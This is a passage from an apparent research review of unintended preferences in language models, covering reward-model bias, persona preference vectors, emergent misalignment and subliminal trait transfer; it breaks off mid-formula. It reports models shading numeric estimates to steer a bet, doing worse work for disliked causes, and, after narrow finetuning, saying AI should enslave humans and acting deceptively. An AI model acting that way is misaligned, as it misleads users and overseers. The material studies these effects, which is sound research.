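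Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed a task. Slama and colleagues gave them 9,427 yes-or-no reading questions and said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they favoured the entity. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers. One model tended to be less accurate when it favoured the entity, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy.

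Tests on longer tasks that required tools, namely 53 research assignments and 16 computer-security challenges, found no effect. Each test compared a model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite, with five runs per task for each entity. The security challenges therefore had 400 runs on each side. If a model succeeded in 80% of independent runs, chance could produce a difference of about five and a half percentage points, so the tests would not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

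In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether models try harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models over countries, religions, animal species and policies, and these predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won, and that outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

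The entry written for the favoured outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. When the researchers added an appeal to make a special effort, the entry won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. The models were therefore able to do better work, and the judges were able to recognise it.

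*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports one case in which models did worse work because of what it would bring about. If winning would fund something plainly harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of comparisons against one written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained the models to reject them, so this may be a trained aversion rather than an unintended preference. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on an experiment of the same design, mentions some rankings that developers are unlikely to have trained on purpose. Models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. Rankings like these did not affect the writing, which is reassuring, although the models may also have treated the sponsor as fiction.

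Preferences can have larger effects when a task's answer is hard to check. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one below it would send money to a bad cause. Another version reversed the rule. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model started at 54 million, called 48 million its honest answer, and kept revising until it reached 36 million.

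Betley and colleagues also tested tastes with no obvious moral content. They had models rate 100 leisure activities and then, in a new conversation, pick one of two at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 picked the activities it had rated highly far more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between rating and selection rate. Giving it a clock as a possible source of randomness lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before choosing a rule for turning the digits into a pick. A coin-flipping tool lowered it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The researchers could not rule out that the ratings partly reflect a model's judgment of what would be good for the friends.

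These experiments suggest that preferences mostly affect what a model chooses when it has to make a choice anyway, such as whom to recommend or which number to settle on. They have much less effect on how hard it works, although Betley and colleagues report from an exploratory experiment that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This difference between choices and effort matters for later generations of models because an older model that writes or scores training text for a newer one makes many small decisions with no single right answer, and preferences have shown up most clearly in such decisions.

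### What models say they value and what their decisions imply

A developer could avoid much of this work if models described their own preferences accurately. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such descriptions on medical decisions. A model read a patient's details and then diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The four problems concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In a separate prompt, the model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient was ill.

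What a model should do depends on this probability and on how bad it considers each mistake. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D.$$

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having an illness. It rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring as half as bad as a false alarm. The expected losses are then 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 2.0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If it rules the illness out instead, its decision doesn't match its ratings. With the other two ratings unchanged, ruling the illness out makes sense only if a missed illness is less than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards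 from a model's decisions about many patients to find the losses that best explained them, allowing for some randomness.

| Model | Decisions that match the model's own description | Decisions that match the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs have an advantage over the self-descriptions because the researchers chose them to explain the decisions. Even so, the figures for self-description are strikingly low for a task with only three options. All the models exaggerated how heavily they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. Their self-descriptions were not reliably better when they described the weights for a particular patient instead of the whole problem.

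The fitted costs also depended on the prompt. Under the plain prompt, some models deferred almost every time. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models made more diagnoses, and the costs implied by their decisions changed substantially. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which should have added no information. Trhlik and colleagues had similarly found that exchange rates shifted between writing tasks. A model's choices predict what it will do next better than its self-descriptions do, but they describe its behaviour under a particular prompt.

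### The model or the persona

If a preference changes with the prompt, it may belong to the character the model is playing. A model told to be a mathematician will choose proofs over poems, but that is little evidence of what the model itself prefers. The helpful assistant is also a character, one that developers make the default through training. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of two models to test whether different personas use the same internal mechanisms to evaluate a task.

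They began with choices. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B each picked which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included mathematics, everyday requests and harmful requests. From these choices the researchers fitted a utility for every task, in the manner of Mazeika and colleagues. They then recorded the model's activations, the long list of numbers that it computes internally as it reads, at the point where a task description ended. A linear probe turns this list, $x$, into a predicted utility:

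$$\hat{u} = w \cdot x + b.$$

Training the probe finds the weights $w$ that make its predictions match the utilities. These weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They remained accurate when the researchers left an entire topic, such as coding, out of the training data. A probe could make such predictions from the content of a task alone, without detecting how the model values it. To test this possibility, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the output of a separate program that encodes the content of text. This second probe predicted the utilities less well.

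Changing the persona while keeping the task fixed gives a stronger test. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a response that complied with each, and read the probe at the end of the response. With Gemma as the default assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. The probe on the text encoder did not show this reversal. So in Gemma the direction seems to represent something like "good according to the current character". In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under the evil persona but did not reverse.

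A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so Gilg and colleagues intervened on the activations. While Gemma was reading a pair of tasks, they added the preference vector to its activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. This raised the chance of Gemma choosing the former to about 99%, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Although the vector was trained only on the default assistant's choices, it also controlled the choices of six other personas. It could even push the evil persona into choosing a harmless task, so the vector probably doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

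The evidence for shared machinery is much weaker outside Gemma. The intervention did not produce a comparable effect in Qwen, and when the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, a probe for one character was essentially uninformative about the other. They suggest that a smaller model might represent several characters' preferences with common internal features, while a larger one keeps them separate. Even in Gemma, the sharing is partial. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, while the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. The probe was clearly a better predictor than the assistant's own utilities, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences.

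Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common set of preferences that all the personas leaned towards, as one might expect if a single agent were behind them, but found no clear sign of one. On this evidence, the liking for leisure questions and the avoidance of unwelcome truths are best read as preferences of the default assistant, the character Wang and colleagues tested. When a new model scores differently from its predecessor, its developer may have changed that default character during training. Testing both models again with the same persona prompts would help show whether the difference extends beyond the default character.

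## Where in training unintended preferences arise

Everything a default assistant prefers goes back to some part of how its developer built it, yet researchers often look for the part responsible and find nothing. A failed search is weak evidence that no reward or dataset caused the preference. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that some reward caused a model's liking for abstract questions, and that an audit would catch half of such causes. If the audit finds nothing, the chance only falls to 67%:

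$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.67.$$

Audits miss causes of unintended preferences because people search for training data that mentions the preference, but the cause may be a tone or format that happens to appear alongside it.

Comparing a model before and after a training stage shows when a preference appeared, but a stage changes many things at once. To find out which change mattered, a developer has to remove one data source or reward and train again. Even then, the preference may not have a single source. If it depends on both a leaning from pretraining and a reward that strengthens it, removing either one will make it disappear.

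### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so two reward models trained on the same human comparisons can start from different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and the others on Meta's Llama.

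The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, they found that a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The new study used 54 such questions and a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, skills) or communion (love, friends).

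Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the Gemma group's top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama group's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so it also favored communion words, but less exclusively. The difference between the groups reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the Llama group doesn't simply score agency words higher regardless of the question. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the groups differed in the same direction whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, so that difference may have little to do with values.

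Christian and colleagues then examined the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The probabilities the models gave to these words as answers showed the same split in both the pretrained and assistant versions, so the split existed before assistant training. The comparison doesn't show which text was responsible, because the two companies' models differ in design as well as in pretraining data.

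The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a known ideal solution,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

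$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer. Any two models define a reward in this way, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. The raw ratio is often largest for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

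$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

A token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 scores 0.31. One that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost zero, even though its log ratio is ten times as large. Going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

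To find out how long the inherited leanings last, the researchers trained their own reward models from the assistant versions of the two small models, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Using a different collection made little difference. More data helped, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to offset the difference between Gemma and Llama. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the others. A pair of public reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves the base model's language ability and may preserve its leanings too.

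These results cover one-word answers and mostly one pair of values. They measure how far apart two reward models are, so closing the gap would not show that either one is neutral. Still, because the later training was the same and only the starting model differed, they are the kind of evidence that Mazeika and colleagues lacked when they suspected that the preferences came from pretraining. A developer who builds a reward model on an older language model may pass on that model's leanings through the reward scores.

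### Features that rewards favour by accident

Human comparisons can also teach a reward model to favour features that the raters did not care about. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A longer answer may also contain more information, so comparing ordinary long and short answers would not isolate the effect of length.

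They therefore made pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by turning a remark about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", and then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. Rewriting tends to change other things as well, such as the smoothness of the prose, so the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original.

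For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority counted as the human choice. Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored the same pairs. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it nearly as often, so that figure alone does not indicate a fault. The reward models did worse on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the human majority in more than half the pairs. Three commercial chat models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

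The researchers also measured how well the difference in a feature between two responses predicted which one was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 with a trained reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Neither correlation is large, but the reward model tended to favour features that people, on the whole, slightly avoided.

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of the two responses used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, a slight imbalance compared with the reward models' strong preference for jargon. The models may have learned this preference from the data, and training may have exaggerated it, but some of it could also have come from the base models.

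Retraining gave more direct evidence. The researchers took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, added it to the losing response, and finetuned the reward models on these edited comparisons. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. Comparisons can therefore weaken such a bias, but this doesn't prove that they created it, because the same training might also correct a bias from pretraining.

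Verbal habits may arise in the same way. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The assistant version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose more steeply, from 0.6 to 51 per million, but the size of that increase is imprecise because the base model used the word only about once in 2.3 million words. The assistant version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its continuations than in the abstracts' real endings.

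The assistant version had gone through instruction training, safety training and training on human preferences, so this comparison does not show which of them was responsible. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains more of the suspect words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words and the other few. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words in 52.4% of these ratings.

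Such a small lead can matter because training magnifies it. A response that wins 52.4% of comparisons leads by about 0.1 points on a reward model's scale. By the formula above, this lead multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1, 2.7 when it is 0.1, and 28 when it is 0.03. Real training doesn't fully reach the optimum that the formula describes, but the calculation shows how a preference that raters would hardly notice in themselves could become an obvious tendency in the model.

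The evidence is weaker for individual words. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise, participants preferred it only 46.6% of the time. They may have recognised the word as typical of AI writing. The abstracts could also have differed in sentence structure, which the study did not control for. OpenAI had an advantage because it could directly inspect the "Nerdy" reward behind its models' creature words.

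### Narrow training with broad effects

Some unintended preferences come from training examples that seem unrelated to them. Betley et al. found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user made it harmful in conversations unrelated to code. The model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This finding fits the terms used here only loosely, because the researchers knew which data caused the behaviour, although they did not expect the behaviour to be so broad.

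In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for harm. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

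The control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The insecure code was identical, so the difference must lie in what the exchange implies about the assistant. Betley and colleagues also found the effect when they finetuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so assistant training is not necessary for it. However, the finetuned base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, where it is hard to distinguish bad code from bad intentions.

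Training examples can cause misalignment even when they aren't harmful. Woodruff's online research note, *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that misaligned models tend to have unpopular tastes in music, art and atmosphere. Woodruff tested the reverse by training GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. The result also held for Qwen2.5-32B.

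One reader objected that the model might have learned to say unpopular things in general, which an automated judge could misclassify as evil. Another replied that the usual test questions include requests for advice where a bad answer is dangerous whether or not it is popular, such as how to clear a jammed pistol. The reply weakens the objection, but Woodruff doesn't test the two possibilities separately. Either way, a developer who screened this data for harmful content would probably have let it through.

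The leading explanation is that narrow training changes which character the model plays. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and finetuning examples act somewhat like evidence about which one is writing now. If each example were 1% more likely to come from a malicious writer than from a careful one, 1,000 examples would multiply the odds of a malicious writer by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Finetuning does not literally perform this calculation, but the comparison suggests why the stated purpose of the examples matters, since a well-meaning teacher would write the same insecure code for a class.

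Evidence for this account comes from the models' internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then look at the text that activates each feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)* identifies the feature that most effectively pushed the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona".

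Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. They finetuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They also trained a comparison model on good advice in the same field, and subtracted one model's average feature activations from the other's to remove changes caused only by the subject matter. In the models trained on harmful advice, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass restrictions were more active, and those linked to refusals and the assistant's identity were less active.

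The researchers then added features to the activations of the well-behaved models. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B raised its misalignment rate to 62%, well above the rate from finetuning. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned Gemma 2 model lowered its rate to about 1%. Only a fifth of the features they had selected as promising caused any misalignment, and the features that changed most in finetuning were not those that had the largest effects.

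Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Finetuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The developers have not disclosed the models' pretraining data, so the documents came from an open collection and may not be where the features originated. Still, the difference between the two finetuning results suggests that pretraining supplies the character and that the form of later examples helps to activate it. An earlier model's answers to users are already in question-and-answer form.

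### What later training adds and removes

Later training can strengthen a leaning, weaken it or hide it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by training preferences into models on purpose. They took survey questions on which the majority answer differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, and trained three base models on them with SFT, either alone or followed by DPO, reinforcement learning, or both.

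Liu and colleagues measured the result with an agreement score, which is the share of answers matching the first group's majority view among all answers that match either group's. A model that learned from a 70% majority and scored 0.9 would have exaggerated the imbalance by 0.2. Every model exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training covered. Liu and colleagues call this amplification, but it compares a model with its data, not with an earlier generation. The exaggeration was weakest when reinforcement learning came last, and it was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

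To test whether more training could remove a preference, the researchers started from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought all of them back to an even split. DPO on a balanced mix left them close to where they started, and removing the strongest preferences took a clear majority of opposing answers. When the sequence included reinforcement learning, sometimes no mixture worked. A likely reason is that when a model gives the same answer in every sample, all the advantages are zero, so there is no training signal.

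Two models with the same final score could also differ in how easily their preferences could be reversed. The table shows how often answers switched to the other group's view when researchers prompted the model to give that view or scaled back the weight changes from the last training stage. All figures are for Llama 3.1 8B after two stages.

| Preference after first stage | Preference after second stage | Flipped by the prompt | Flipped by scaling back the last stage |
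|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% | 7% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% |

The prompt almost never changed the answers of the models in the bottom row, so an ordinary test would make their new preference look stable. Scaling back the last stage of training flipped most of their answers. This is partly an effect of the test itself, which moves the weights back towards their earlier state, but further finetuning on opposing answers also flipped these models more often than those whose preference had never changed. A developer who trains a preference away and then finetunes the model again for another purpose may therefore see it return. Smaller models trained only on these models' answers to maths, general-knowledge and reasoning questions also acquired the preferences.

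Liu and colleagues planted preferences after pretraining, so their experiments don't directly measure how long a pretrained tendency lasts. The best evidence for that comes from the reward models, where the base model's influence shrank with more data but sometimes remained after hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent research by Murthy and colleagues, who found that differences between base models narrowed during preference training but did not vanish. If pretrained tendencies respond to later training as planted ones do, training a model to imitate balanced examples should remove them more reliably than DPO on balanced pairs.

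## How a trait passes through training data

Training data can pass a trait from an earlier model to a later one in three ways. The earlier model's answers may show the trait openly, as flattering answers do. Its text may also pass on the trait through subliminal learning, in patterns such as slightly unusual choices of numbers. And people may write on the web about how AI systems behave, which teaches a new model what an AI is supposed to be like. A developer can find flattery by reading a sample of the data, but the other two are harder to spot because the numbers look ordinary and an article about AI looks like any other article.

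### Answers that show the trait

Supervised finetuning copies a visible trait because copying it lowers the loss. Suppose a teacher opens a share $q$ of its answers with a compliment, and the student does so with probability $p$. The average loss on that choice is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. A student that imitated perfectly would therefore pay compliments exactly as often as its teacher. If the teacher does so in 30 of every 100 answers and a filter removes 24 of those 30, then 6 of the remaining 76 contain a compliment, and the student's rate falls to about 8%. Real students don't match their data this exactly. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on survey answers, for example, exaggerated the majority view.

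Filters also miss faint signs of a trait. Draganov and colleagues gave a teacher model a liking for Catholicism, collected its answers to everyday instructions, and removed every answer that a set of rules or an AI judge linked to Catholicism. Student models trained on the rest still came to favour Catholicism. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that part of the reason was that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer judge with the same instructions rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained these words, compared with 2% of the others. When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered it with the newer judge, students named Catholicism about half as often, although they tried this only once. Some of the transfer that had seemed hidden therefore came from detectable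 signs of the trait that the first filter had missed.

### Numbers that carry a liking for cats

In a July 2025 preprint, Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated subliminal learning with sequences of numbers, which leave much less room for such clues. *Nature* published the paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

The researchers first tell the teacher that it loves an animal, such as the cat, in a system prompt (text that precedes the conversation). The teacher then continues short sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the system prompt. The researchers train it on the remaining sequences with ordinary supervised finetuning, then ask it 50 differently worded questions about its favourite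 animal.

Feng and colleagues followed this procedure with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, one student named the cat in 87% of its answers. Another student, trained by updating all the weights instead of adding a small adapter, did so in 3%. Researchers disagree about what this difference means. Many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mention the teacher's animal in stories or everyday advice.

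Comparing the student with the untrained model does not show that the teacher's liking caused the change, because training on numbers can shift a model's favourites in other ways. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the untrained model named blue in 88.5% of its answers about its favourite colour. Early in training, blue had become a less likely answer with 29 of the 30 teachers, each of which loved a different colour. A better control is a second student trained on numbers from a teacher without the specific liking. For some of their experiments, Zhao and Zhong trained such a student on numbers from a teacher told only that it loved "two colors".

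Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a readable message about cats, since any capable student should be able to pick one up. Some transfer can still occur between different base models. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, and it named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained with the same data and settings did so in 57% to 80% of theirs.

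The connection between cats and particular numbers may be an accident of how one model's weights are arranged. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise made subliminal learning substantially stronger but barely changed the model's preferences. This is consistent with accidental connections carrying the trait, though it doesn't rule out other ways the trait could pass.

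The biased model doesn't even have to write the data. In a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, it only helps to choose pairs from an existing collection of preferred and rejected responses. Each pair gets the score

$$w=\left[\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}\right]-\left[\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}\right],$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $s$ is an instruction to love owls. The score is high if the instruction makes the model favour the preferred response more than it otherwise would. Feng and colleagues kept high-scoring pairs from public datasets and trained students on them with DPO, and many of the students acquired a liking for owls.

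### Why shared starting weights matter

A short derivation shows why a student that starts from the teacher's original weights can pick up more than its data seem to contain. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher to $\theta_0+\varepsilon D$, where $D$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of a model's outputs on the training prompts, which have nothing to do with the trait. For a small change in the weights,

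$$f(\theta_0+\varepsilon D)\approx f(\theta_0)+\varepsilon JD.$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student tries to match the teacher by reducing the squared gap $\tfrac12\lVert f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+\varepsilon D)\rVert^2$. One small step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, changes its weights by

$$\Delta=\eta\varepsilon\,J^{\top}JD.$$

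The dot product of this step with $D$ is positive if the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, and it equals

$$D\cdot\Delta=\eta\varepsilon\,D^{\top}J^{\top}JD=\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert JD\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher. The step is zero only if $JD=0$, which means that the teacher's change didn't affect these outputs. Language models match probabilities instead of minimising squared gaps, which puts another matrix between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but the product still can't be negative.

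For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with $D=(1,2)$ and $J=(3,-1)$. Then $JD=3-2=1$, and the student's step is proportional to $(3,-1)$. The dot product of $(3,-1)$ with $D$ is also 1, so the student moves towards the teacher overall, although its second weight moves away from the teacher's.

The guarantee disappears if the student starts from other weights, $\theta_1$, with its own Jacobian $K$. The dot product is then proportional to

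$$(KD)\cdot\big(f(\theta_0)-f(\theta_1)+\varepsilon JD\big),$$

which can have either sign. If the two models have different architectures, $D$ doesn't correspond to any direction in the student's weights at all. Transfer can still happen, but this argument gives no reason to expect it.

Even with shared weights, the result covers only one small step of plain gradient descent towards a teacher that has moved only slightly. Most researchers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the change to each weight. In the example, Adam's first step would change the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, $(1,-1)$, and the dot product with $D$ would be −1. In many of the number experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student, plus a system prompt. The derivation then applies only if some small change to the weights would have had the same effect as the prompt.

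Moving closer to the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee behaving more like the teacher, either. If a liking for cats depended only on the second weight in the example, the teacher's change would strengthen the liking and the student's step would weaken it. The guarantee extends to behaviour only under the stronger assumption that the teacher acquired the trait through a single small gradient step on the trait itself. In that case $D$ is the direction $g$ that increases the trait fastest, and the student's step changes the trait in proportion to $\lVert Jg\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive this version of the guarantee for a small classifier in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

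### From one step to many

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated subliminal learning in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs. The teacher was trained on labelled images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no digit images or labels, yet it recognised more than half of the test digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

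Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with different random starting weights. The students averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, they compared the direction that would best match the extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two directions were slightly aligned on 78% of the steps. Their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

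This slight agreement was essential. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.1%, though the students still matched the extra outputs as well as before. They also tested a proposed remedy that holds the student close to the starting model early in training. It reduced the agreement for a while, but final accuracy fell only to 49.0%. So in this small network, the effect that the theory describes for one step continues over a whole training run.

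How well a trait passes to the student also depends on how far the teacher has moved from the starting weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, compared quantum models with ordinary networks. As the teacher moved further, the students' accuracy first rose, because the teacher had more to pass on, and then fell as the straight-line approximation broke down.

A student can start from the same weights as its teacher and still pick up almost none of the teacher's trait. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, teachers learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and students with the same starting weights learned only to match the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. A narrow, fully connected student confused the clothes about 41% as often as its teacher, but convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, hardly confused them at all. In the convolutional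 networks, the part of the teacher's change that concerned clothing barely affected its outputs for digits.

### The dispute over adapters

Researchers often finetune open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. For an original weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

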